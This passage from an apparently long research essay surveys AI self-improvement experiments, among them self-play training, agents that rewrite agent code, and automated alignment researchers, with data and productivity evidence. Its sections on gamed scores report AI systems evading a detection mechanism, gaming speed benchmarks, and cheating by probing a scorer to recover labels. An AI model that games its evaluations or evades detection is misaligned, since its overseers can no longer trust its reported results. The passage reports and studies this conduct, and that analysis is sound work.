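A collapse also need not do much damage if the developer notices it. When Lin restarted training from the model saved at step 50, it recovered to 81% after 20 more steps, whereas the model saved at step 150 ended at zero. A rule that kept the best version from each run and stopped the next run soon after the expected peak raised the larger model's final average from 11.8% to 22.2%, though with only three repetitions. A developer who retrains a model every day would therefore need tests at least as trustworthy as the rewards, and would need to go back to yesterday's model when today's is worse.

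## Experiments in which models also write their own problems

In most experiments with checked outputs, people wrote the problems. Since 2025, researchers have also had models write their own, which is the closest test so far of whether a language model can improve without human-derived data. Small models trained this way got better at mathematics and programming, often by about as much as models trained on human-written problems. But most of the improvement came early, and it often reversed as training continued.

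### Absolute Zero

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a single language model write and solve programming puzzles. Each puzzle is built from a short program, an input and the resulting output, and the model has to work out a missing part. For example, given a program that doubles every number in a list and adds up the results, it might have to predict the output for the list 1, 2, 3, which is 12. Or it might be given the program and the output 12, and have to find a list that produces it. In a third kind of puzzle, it is given a description and some inputs and outputs and has to write the program, which is then run in Python on examples the model wasn't shown to test it.

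Each training step goes roughly as follows.

1. The model looks at some of its earlier puzzles and writes a new one that should be different.
2. Python runs the new program twice. The system discards the puzzle if the program crashes, uses a banned feature such as random numbers, or gives two different outputs.
3. The model tries the puzzle eight times, which gives an estimate of its difficulty.
4. The model answers a batch of puzzles, and Python checks the answers.
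5. Reinforcement learning updates the model, rewarding both correct answers and puzzles of a useful difficulty.

The reward for writing a puzzle is 1 − s, where s is the share of the eight attempts that succeed. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the reward is zero. A puzzle the model solves four times out of eight earns 0.5, and one it solves only once earns 0.875. Zhao and colleagues describe the aim as moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward to puzzles the model can only just solve.

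The loop started from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and ran for 500 steps. Everything else came from the prompts and from pretraining, which included human text. The table shows average test scores before and after the run.

| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion weights | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
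| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |

The models improved more at mathematics than at coding, although every puzzle was about a program. Python puzzles are unlikely to teach competition mathematics, so the training probably made the models better at using what they already knew. The small gain for Llama, which started much weaker, fits that explanation.

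The 7-billion-weight coding model averaged 50.4 overall, 1.8 points more than the best comparable model trained on human problems. However, the two were trained from different starting models. When the starting model was the ordinary Qwen2.5, training on 57,000 collected problems led to an average of 48.6, while Absolute Zero led to 46.8. It is impressive that the self-written puzzles were nearly as useful as the collected problems, but they weren't clearly better.

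Training the model to write puzzles improved its performance only slightly. When Zhao and colleagues trained it only to solve them, its average score was 1.4 points lower. The same model still wrote the puzzles, so learning to solve them may also have made it better at writing them. But the result gives little support to the idea that the model was improving its own training process, as recursive self-improvement requires.

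### R-Zero

Absolute Zero depends on Python to supply the right answers. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to do without any outside checker. They made two copies of a base model, a "challenger" that writes mathematics problems and a "solver" that answers them. Apart from the pretrained weights, the main human contribution to the problems was a prompt telling the challenger to act as an expert writer of competition problems and aim for ones that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve.

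The challenger trains first in each round. The solver answers each new problem ten times, and the most common answer counts as correct. If p is the share of the ten that match it, the challenger's reward is

1 − 2|p − ½|

The challenger's reward is highest when half the answers match and zero when they all do. A penalty for similar wording discourages the challenger from filling a batch with near-copies.

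The challenger then writes 8,000 problems, and the system keeps those on which between three and seven of the solver's ten answers match. About half remain. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) reports between 3,939 and 4,376 in each of the first three rounds of one run. The solver trains on the remaining problems for 15 steps, with a reward for giving the majority answer, and the next round begins.

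After three rounds of R-Zero, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights had raised its average score across seven mathematics tests from 42.6 to 49.1. The 8-billion-weight version rose from 49.2 to 54.7, and a 3-billion-weight model derived from Llama rose from 26.6 to 29.3. Training the 4-billion-weight model on an existing set of labelled mathematics problems did slightly better than R-Zero on six of ten tests. Training with R-Zero first and then on the labelled problems scored 2.35 points higher than training on the labelled problems alone, so self-written problems can be a useful supplement even when human ones are available.

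Learning to write problems mattered more here than in Absolute Zero. With an untrained challenger, the 4-billion-weight model reached only 45.0, so training the challenger accounts for about four of the 6.5 points gained. The problems also got harder, as intended. Huang and colleagues found that the solver from round 1 got 59% of the first round's problems right but only 47% of the third round's, when graded against GPT-4o's answers. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), which builds on R-Zero, the solver's reward likewise dropped sharply whenever a fresh batch of problems arrived. Training can stall when a fixed set of problems becomes too easy, and a model that writes its own problems can avoid this.

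### Wrong answers and repeated problems

The majority answer is wrong more often on harder problems. Huang and colleagues tracked this in the 4-billion-weight model by checking the answers with Google's Gemini.

| Round | Average mathematics score | Majority answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 42.6 | – |
| 1 | 48.1 | 71% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 49% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42% |

A separate sample judged by GPT-4o showed a smaller drop over the first three rounds, from 79% to 63%. R-Zero's filter may contribute to the problem because, along with questions on which the solver's answers are too scattered, it removes those on which eight or more answers agree, where the majority is most likely to be right.

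Wrong answers can't be the whole explanation, though. A model with 0.6 billion weights began to decline after the first round, when 71% of its majority answers were correct, while the 4-billion-weight model was still improving when 49% of its majority answers were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-generated data also reduced variety or amplified the models' biases. Using separate models for the two roles helped. When one model did both jobs, its score peaked at 47.3 after the first round and fell to 43.9 by the fourth, perhaps because it was overconfident about problems it had written.

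In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence of narrowing. They had GPT-4o compare each new R-Zero problem with the three most similar ones from earlier rounds. The share that essentially repeated an earlier problem rose from 71% to 84%. The penalty for similar wording did not detect this repetition because it compared problems only within a batch and only by their words. For example, a question about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits shares few words with one about the wheels of cars and bicycles, but both require the same pair of equations.

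To fix this, they translated each problem into a program that would solve it, then penalised the challenger if the program resembled those from earlier rounds. They also mixed some old problems into the solver's training data. With these changes, the 4-billion-weight model reached 50.7 after three rounds and 52.6 after five. Under R-Zero, the same model fell from 49.1 after three rounds to 42.9 after five, losing nearly all its gains. The 8-billion-weight model declined less under R-Zero, from 54.7 to 53.1.

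R-Diverse kept improving for five rounds, but its average gain fell from 2.7 points a round in the first three to about one in the last two. More than half of its problems still repeated earlier ones. The loop was also no longer entirely self-contained, because it used two outside models to translate and compare problems, though not to supply answers.

### Checking problems before training on them

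R-Zero has no outside check on whether a problem makes sense. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested how much such a check matters. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write Python programs and predict their outputs, much as in Absolute Zero. A "gate" admitted a program to the training pool only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. With the gate off, the pool accepted anything the system could read as a program and an input.

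They also varied the rewards. The solver earned a reward either for predicting the true output or for agreeing with its other answers to the same puzzle. The proposer earned more for harder puzzles, with difficulty measured against either the true output or the output the proposer had claimed. They then repeated the experiment in a toy language with 15 operators and only whole-number outputs. The table shows accuracy on held-out puzzles.

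| Gate | Proposer's answer key | Solver's reward | Python (initially 14%) | Toy language (initially 53%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | True output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Own claim | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Own claim | True output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
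| Off | Own claim | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

Every combination tested was stable with the gate on, but none prevented collapse in Python with it off. Solvers rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer every time, and within about 200 steps they agreed almost perfectly but were almost always wrong. Solvers rewarded for true outputs failed because the proposer wrote programs whose output changed unpredictably from one run to the next, such as one that prints a collection in an arbitrary order, so the solvers had no fixed answer to learn.

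Every valid expression in the toy language has exactly one answer, so that kind of failure can't occur. As a result, solvers rewarded for true outputs stayed near their starting accuracy without the gate, though they didn't clearly improve. How dangerous it is to remove the gate therefore depends partly on whether the environment itself rules out bad problems.

The most surprising result is that the agreement reward stayed stable, since majority voting on human-written problems eventually fails. It might still fail in longer runs, because these went on for at most 700 steps, and the most stable majority-vote runs lasted longer than that before failing. The gate also benefited from Python, which produces a puzzle's answer while checking that the puzzle is valid. A subject such as history would need another way to tell well-posed questions from bad ones.

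Access to true answers can even speed up a collapse. Pu and colleagues compared two runs without a gate in which the solver's reward depended on agreement. The run that based the proposer's reward on true outputs collapsed faster than the one that based it on the proposer's own claims. They call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They explain that a proposer with access to true outputs writes cleaner programs, which make it easier for the solver's answers to converge, and the solver is rewarded for converging even on a wrong answer. The proposer's reward gives it no incentive to correct the solver, because that reward is highest when the solver is wrong. Both runs ended near zero, and the same pair of rewards worked well with the gate on, so the missing gate allowed the failure and the true answers only sped it up.

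In runs using agreement and the proposer's own claims, Pu and colleagues admitted a random share of the programs that had failed the check. Admitting 5% of them barely changed the final accuracy, although the solver's agreement was already diverging from the truth on the training puzzles. Accuracy was still 65% when they admitted 20% of the failed programs, but fell to 0.4% when they admitted 40%. Even at 40%, a broader average that included other tasks stayed slightly above its starting level, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the collapse.

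In another run, they opened the gate to 5% after 150 steps of strict checking. By step 500 its accuracy was 48%, compared with 69% with a strict gate. It did worse than the run that had admitted 5% from the start, which suggests that results vary considerably between runs.

Learning stalled even with the strict gate. When both rewards used true outputs, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly until about step 440 by practising on old puzzles, and then stagnated. In the strict run with neither reward using true outputs, fewer than 1% of new puzzles entered the pool late in training, mainly because the others were the wrong difficulty for the solver. Pu and colleagues suggest a better-designed curriculum or occasional batches of outside problems.

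### How long the gains last

Wang and colleagues' 15-round run, in which accuracy peaked at round 4, used R-Zero with a 4-billion-weight model. Accuracy on 500 held-out problems fell from 43.0% at the peak to 28.9% by the last round. The share of problems the model could solve at least once in eight tries fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, and the number of different correct solutions it found per problem nearly halved.

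Wang and colleagues tracked six self-training methods, including Absolute Zero and R-Diverse, over 15 rounds. All six improved, levelled off and then declined. Despite its five good rounds, R-Diverse therefore seems only to delay the decline. Stopping each run once its new data contained little that was unfamiliar raised the average final accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, less than a point below what the best saved versions would have achieved. Wang and colleagues then added outside data to their own improved version of R-Zero, choosing examples that resembled the model's mistakes, and this raised its mathematics score by another 2.1 points.

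Outside examples may help partly by making the problems more varied. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, had models write 1,000 instructions under various conditions and estimated how many distinct kinds they contained. The most varied set they report without examples came from DeepSeek-V4 and scored 12.0. Prompting with 175 human-written tasks produced a score of 29.1, higher than the 20.0 for those tasks themselves. A small amount of human data may therefore add a lot of variety, although the experiment didn't test whether that variety improves training.

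Nearly all this evidence comes from mathematics and programming. Yu and colleagues surveyed the field and found that most self-play studies concern subjects with checkable answers. *Dr. Zero* (2026) extends the approach to agents that search for information, *LongZero* (2026) extends it to long documents, and *MM-Zero* (2026) extends it to questions about images. In *MM-Zero*, a model writes code that draws the images.

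Subjects without checkable answers need another way to judge responses, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a model to do this. Yu and colleagues tested how easily such judges are misled, using 150 cases designed to expose bias toward length, neat formatting or a confident tone. Nine judge models picked the better answer only 36% to 54% of the time, roughly the same as guessing. Giving them explicit marking criteria raised this to between 64% and 84%, but this requires someone to supply good criteria.

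Without an outside check on answers, R-Zero improved for one to four rounds, depending on the model and the experiment, and R-Diverse improved for at least five. Three rounds of R-Zero train the solver for only 45 steps, whereas loops that check answers with Python have improved for several hundred. Steps differ in size between experiments, so the comparison is rough, but a sound checker seems to make the gains last longer.

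None of these experiments shows gains that grow steadily from round to round. In the R-Zero run with four recorded rounds, the score rose by 5.5 points in the first round, 0.4 in the second and 0.7 in the third, then fell by 2.6 in the fourth. The difference between 0.4 and 0.7 is too small to mean much. Test scores are an imperfect measure of acceleration, since the last few points may be harder to gain than the first few. That could explain why progress slows, but not why a model gets worse at problems it used to solve.

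The most encouraging evidence for compounding is that larger models gained more from Absolute Zero. The coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points overall. Each round might be more productive than the last if the loop could make the smallest model more like the largest, but the larger models' advantage came from size and pretraining, which the loop did not provide. Larger models also took longer to decline under R-Zero. Much bigger models might therefore improve for many more rounds, but experiments on models with at most 14 billion parameters can't show whether they would.

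## Experiments in which AI revises the process that improves it

Self-play changes what a model trains on, but people still design the training procedure. If that procedure never improves, the gains tend to run out, as they did in R-Zero. Researchers have therefore tried letting AI revise the procedure.

When an AI revises the process that improves it, the result may be a better improver or only a system that is better at its task. A swap test can distinguish the two by comparing the old and new improvers from the same starting point. Four systems come close enough to recursion for the test to be worth applying: SEAL, from MIT; the Darwin Gödel Machine, from the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI; AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind; and AIDE², from the start-up Weco. In all four, people chose the goal and the test used to measure progress toward it.

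| System | What changes | What stays fixed | The test people chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | A model's weights, through training data it writes | The method of updating the weights | Questions with known answers |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | An agent's code | The language model, and the rules for choosing which agent to modify | Coding benchmarks |
| AlphaEvolve | Code for a given task, such as part of Gemini's training | AlphaEvolve's own search procedure | A program that scores each attempt |
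| AIDE² | A research agent's code | The language models, and the agent that does the rewriting | Hidden scores on AI research tasks |

### Learning to write better training data

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to write some of its own training data. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights reads a short passage and lists some of its implications. A copy of the model trains on the passage and the list, then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The model writes five lists for each of 50 passages, and an outer loop trains it to write more lists like the ones that led to the best scores.

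The model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before training on the passage, and 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Adding its own notes to the training data raised that to 39.7%, and using notes from the much larger GPT-4.1 instead raised it to 46.3%. After two rounds of the outer loop, the model scored 47.0% with its own notes.

The rise from 39.7% to 47.0% suggests that the model got better at producing training data, which is a modest kind of recursion. The comparison isn't quite a swap test, because the model that wrote the better notes had also changed as a learner. The improvement also doesn't produce further improvement on its own, because notes about medieval trade help the model answer questions about medieval trade but don't teach it to write better notes. Only the outer loop, which people designed, does that, and further rounds added little.

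In principle a model could write any program for changing itself, but *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that SEAL lets it produce only training data and settings, which a fixed update method then applies. In a second SEAL experiment, a small Llama model chose its settings from a menu to learn visual puzzles. On eight puzzles selected to be solvable, 72.5% of its choices led to the right answer, up from 20% before outer-loop training. With settings that people had tuned, the model solved all eight.

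SEAL is also slow, because judging each list requires training and testing a copy of the model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. Judging the 250 lists in one round would take two to three hours if done one after another. The model's scores on earlier passages also gradually fell as it learned new ones.

### A faster routine for training Gemini

AlphaEvolve improves programs by trial and error. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes it, a person supplies instructions, starting code and an evaluator. Language models propose changes, the evaluator scores them, and the best correct programs go into a database that the models draw on for their next proposals.

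DeepMind used AlphaEvolve on part of the training process for Gemini, the model family that powers it. According to the Chinese overview by 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, AlphaEvolve made an important matrix-multiplication routine 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by about 1%. These figures imply that the routine took up about 5% of training time, which is the most that speeding it up could save. Halving the training time would take nearly 70 successive savings of 1%.

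This is a feedback loop in which a Gemini model helped make later Gemini models more efficient to train, but it isn't evidence that the later models were better at finding such efficiency gains. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) makes the related point that AlphaEvolve improves the program it is given but doesn't change its own search procedure.

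People can also contribute more than the list of inputs suggests. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that mathematicians and other experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions.

### Agents that rewrite agent code

An AI agent consists of a language model and the code around it, which supplies the prompts, tools, memory and rules for deciding what to try next. This code is much easier to change than the model, and language models are good at writing code.

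The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system keeps an archive of coding agents and repeats four steps.

1. It picks an agent, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The agent reads records of its own failures and proposes a new feature.
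3. The agent writes the feature into its own code.
4. The new version takes a coding test, and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, up from 20%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. The same code also helped a newer model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

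*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system in which one agent rewrites another agent that does AI research. Each rewritten agent worked on tasks such as training models and improving prompts, on a fixed budget. The system kept the new version only if it beat the previous best on scores the agent never saw. Over eight days, the system accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites. The average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two other full runs produced two and four accepted rewrites.

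The starting agent always built on its best solution so far and put its whole history into every prompt. The final version divided its effort among five strategies and used short summaries instead of the full history. This made prompts between 7 and about 50 times smaller by the end of a run, so a fixed budget allowed more attempts. Srikanth and colleagues also tested the agents on four benchmarks that were not used to choose the rewrites (higher scores are better).

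| Benchmark | Starting agent | After rewrite 47 | After rewrite 85 | Weco's human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| Machine-learning competitions | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| Weather forecasting | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |
| Machine-learning research code | 15.0 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 19.6 |

The gains are real, but most of them had come by rewrite 47, and the last two accepted rewrites clearly helped only in programming contests. Comparing eight days with two years also overstates the difference, because the agent that did the rewriting was itself the product of those two years of human work.

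Better agent code can sometimes make up for a weaker model. In programming contests, the final version of the code scored 1,858 on Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap model, with a larger budget, while the starting version scored 1,796 on the much stronger Claude Fable 5. In the machine-learning competitions, though, the new code made almost no difference to Fable 5's results.

### Whether the new agents were better improvers

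Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent which gets better at coding must also get better at improving itself, because rewriting its own code is a coding task. This is plausible, since a more precise editing tool helps with both. But their best agent on SWE-bench descended from two versions that had scored worse than their parents, so an agent's score only imperfectly predicts how well its descendants will do. A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, therefore guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform, a measure that *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) calls "metaproductivity".

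Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent did all the rewriting. Its gains tapered off quickly, and 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 gives its final SWE-bench score as 39%, against 50% for the full system. This comparison is close to a swap test, and its result favours recursion. However, even the top agents were tested on at most 200 of the benchmark's tasks, and with 200 tasks, chance alone could move a score of 50% by about 7 points in either direction. The comparison also can't show whether a better improver's advantage would keep growing.

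In the main AIDE² run, the same human-built agent did all the editing. Srikanth and colleagues still call the process recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the code that the next round edits. They then ran what they call the "ignition test", in which they put the agent from rewrite 47 in charge of further rewriting and compared it with the human-built agent doing the same job. Each agent had three runs of 50 steps from the same starting point.

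The average final scores were 0.780 for the new agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The new agent got close to its final score in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built agent. This would be an important advantage if more runs confirmed it, but Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs too few to tell and say that more would be prohibitively expensive. According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, Weco claims only that self-improvement has become more cost-effective than human engineering, not that the improved agent is better at making improvements or that progress accelerates on a fixed budget.

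The agent from rewrite 47 had matched or beaten the human-built one on all four outside benchmarks, but it wasn't clearly better at improving agents. This is a reason to doubt the assumption behind the Darwin Gödel Machine that skill at the task carries over to skill at self-improvement, though three runs are too few to refute it.

### Gamed scores

A loop that keeps whatever scores well will also keep changes that raise the score without improving the system. When Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce made-up statements with the Darwin Gödel Machine, it sometimes evaded the detection mechanism instead, according to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷.

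AIDE² guards against this by hiding the scores that decide which agents survive. About a quarter of the rewrites it tested and rejected had higher visible scores than the current best. Without the hidden scores, the system might have adopted those rewrites.

Srikanth and colleagues also checked for false gains when agents wrote faster routines for graphics chips, a task they hadn't used to select agents. They counted a routine as gamed if it was faster in isolation but lost more than half of that speed-up, or crashed, when they used it to train a real model. The starting agent gamed 55% of the 38 cases, the final agent 32%, and the human-built agent 39%. The fall from 21 cases to 12 is encouraging, but the final agent gamed only three fewer cases than the human-built one. Weco first announced a fall from 63% to 34%, according to The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026).

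In one instance, AIDE²'s final agent found and patched a flaw in the test that made a scoring program crash on every case if any one failed.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

None of these loops had to choose a research direction from scratch. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave AI agents more freedom. The agents' problem was how to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one, which makes mistakes. The score is the share of a performance gap that a method recovers:

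(student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is what the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best possible score is 80%, a student that recovers 23% of the gap between them scores 64.6%, and one that recovers 97% scores 79.4%.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23%. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, with 800 hours of combined work at a cost of about $18,000. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared results, but people suggested a different vague starting direction to each one. Without those suggestions, the agents settled on similar ideas and recovered well short of 97%, though still almost three times as much as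 the researchers.

The winning method also recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding. The runner-up recovered 75% on mathematics but made coding worse. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, the gain was half a percentage point, which was within the noise. The team tested only one idea and suspects that it applied the idea badly, but the agents had also been free to exploit quirks of two small models and one dataset.

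The agents could submit as many answers as they liked, and some found ways to cheat. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. Others changed one answer at a time and watched the score to work out the correct labels. No one on the team had predicted these tricks, but the team disqualified the cheating entries it detected.

Anthropic says it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, because a single number measures success. A general solution, in which a strong model learns reliably from a weak judge, would let developers train models on tasks that have no good verifier, where self-generated data has helped least.

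A later experiment at Anthropic had more success at full scale. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours looking for ways to correct faults such as deception in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Its best method closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the chosen tests, compared with 72% for the released version. A weaker model can do useful work on a stronger one, at least when people supply the tests. In the wider study, a monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of the agents' work.

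### Choosing experiments

A researcher who chooses experiments well gets more out of the same computing power. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight research tasks, such as selecting pretraining data. The model being tested chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one in every test, ran them. Each attempt had 40 hours on one chip.

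They recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. A model that takes 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40 hours has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. A model's attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, including pay.

The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before. Final scores have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. The two trends are compatible because the last gains on a task take the most computing. Suppose an expert reaches 90% of their final score in 10 hours and needs another 30 for the rest. A model that learns only slightly more from each experiment might match the expert's score without most of those 30 hours, yet not finish much higher. The faster trend matters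 if computing power is scarce, but it doesn't mean the results are improving equally fast.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions. Most used known methods or combined them, a few changed a known method, and none contained a new component. The experts' submissions contained none either, so the tasks may not have required invention.

Real research also rarely comes with a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although the experts it was compared with could see their scores. TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving, since people chose all eight problems.

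## What frontier developers' data use and pace of progress show

TasteVal and Anthropic's automated research project tested AI on research problems that people had chosen. The behavior of AI companies gives evidence about the whole process of building a model. If models no longer needed human-derived data, companies should be buying less of it, but they still pay large sums for human data. If AI were speeding up its own development, new models should be improving faster than before, and progress at Anthropic has sped up to roughly twice its earlier pace.

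### The remaining stock of human text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated in *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024) that there are about 300 trillion tokens of public human-written text worth training on, with an uncertainty range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate accounts for the text's quality and for the benefit of training on the same text several times. They expected language models to use up this stock between 2026 and 2032.

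The Chinese company Alibaba trained its 2025 model Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, or 12% of the central estimate. If training sets tripled in size every year, they would reach that estimate in about two years. But a 2022 version of the same study forecast that high-quality text would run out before 2026. The updated version gave a later date, partly because well-filtered web pages had turned out to be nearly as good as books and articles.

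After reaching the limit, developers could still train every future model on the same 300 trillion tokens, and they could rephrase that text. They would lose only the gains from adding more human text each year, so the limit matters most if those gains have been driving progress.

### Synthetic data in published models

Developers of open models disclose the most about synthetic data. Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3 describes using the previous generation of Qwen models to write trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, and code. This counts as self-generated data because a direct predecessor wrote it, and there is far more of it than in any of the academic experiments. Microsoft reported in 2024 that synthetic text made up 40% of the training mixture for Phi-4, a small model, and rewritten web pages another 15%. Much of this was distillation, since Phi-4 learned largely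 from a version of GPT-4, but Phi-4 beat that teacher on science and mathematics questions.

The companies with the strongest models say much less. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 lists the model's sources of training data but not their proportions. The sources are public web pages, data from other companies, work by paid contractors, conversations from users who agreed to share them, and data Anthropic generated itself.

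Even a very high share of synthetic training data would not prove that a model's progress is independent of human input, because a web page rephrased by a model counts as synthetic even though a person supplied its content. The argument about takeoff depends on how much worse the model would be if people had contributed nothing new.

Developers rarely publish how much of their computing power goes into generating data, but simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight in the model, and training on it takes about six. If a developer trains on everything the model generates, generation therefore takes a quarter of the total computation. If the model generates 16 answers and the developer trains on only the best one, generation takes 32 operations for every six used in training, or 84% of the total. Strict selection improves the data but requires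 more computation, so a company that replaces people with self-generated data needs more computing power.

### What companies pay people for

Reuters reported in 2025 that Surge AI, a company that hires people to write and grade training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue in 2024. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals for the same kind of work, was paying its contractors over $1.5 million a day by October 2025. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments within a year. Barber and Denain found that tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each, so $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million of them.

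This spending is evidence against full independence, because a company that could get equally good tasks and graders from its own model would have little reason to pay a surgeon to write them. It is also consistent with the experiments, in which models improved for longer when something outside the model checked the work or supplied new problems.

But a few hundred dollars for a task is little compared with what a leading developer spends on computing power, so human-written tasks would be worth buying even if they improved the model only slightly. In the R-Zero experiments, for instance, human-written problems still helped a model that had already trained on its own. Spending on experts can also rise while dependence on them falls. If a company doubles that spending but its models turn each expert's task into a thousand variations, people write a smaller share of the training data. The AI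 company employee who generated about a thousand environments with internal tools was doing something similar.

A developer's purchase of human data therefore shows that the data is useful, but not whether progress would slow much without it. To find out, the developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the newest human data and one without, and compare them.

Epoch AI suggests that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better data. If so, AI could speed up development substantially just by getting good at preparing data. Epoch AI also warns that existing estimates of software progress rest on weak assumptions, some of which could change the result almost tenfold.

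### Eight times the code

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic also reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. That amount had been flat for four years before it began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it. It climbed faster in 2026 as Claude worked for longer without help.

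Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Code is only part of research, and a longer program isn't necessarily more useful.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR who was giving his own opinion, worked out what the figure might imply. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI hasn't helped with the other half. A standard economic formula then gives their new output as

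8^0.5 × 1^0.5 ≈ 2.8

times the old. One might expect the answer to depend heavily on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking. It mostly doesn't. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would not have bothered to write eight times as much unless coding had become extremely fast, and in that case they also gained a lot of time for thinking.

The result is more sensitive to the value of the extra code. In a METR trial in early 2025, programmers allowed to use AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines for comparable tasks. Dividing the eightfold figure by 1.8 gives 4.4. Some of the extra code may also be barely useful, such as code for an attractive project chart that nobody would have drawn by hand. If AI also speeds up important code less than trivial code, Kwa finds that researchers are about twice as productive. His overall estimate was about 2.5.

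Research also needs computing power for experiments. One rule of thumb, from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, is that the speed of research is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

With 2.8 times the labour and the same computing power, research goes about 1.8 times as fast. An eightfold increase in code could therefore mean that development is not quite twice as fast, even if none of the code is wordy or useless.

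### METR's investigation of Anthropic

A more direct approach is to measure how quickly the models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most detailed attempt by outsiders. METR is a nonprofit funded by donations and took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

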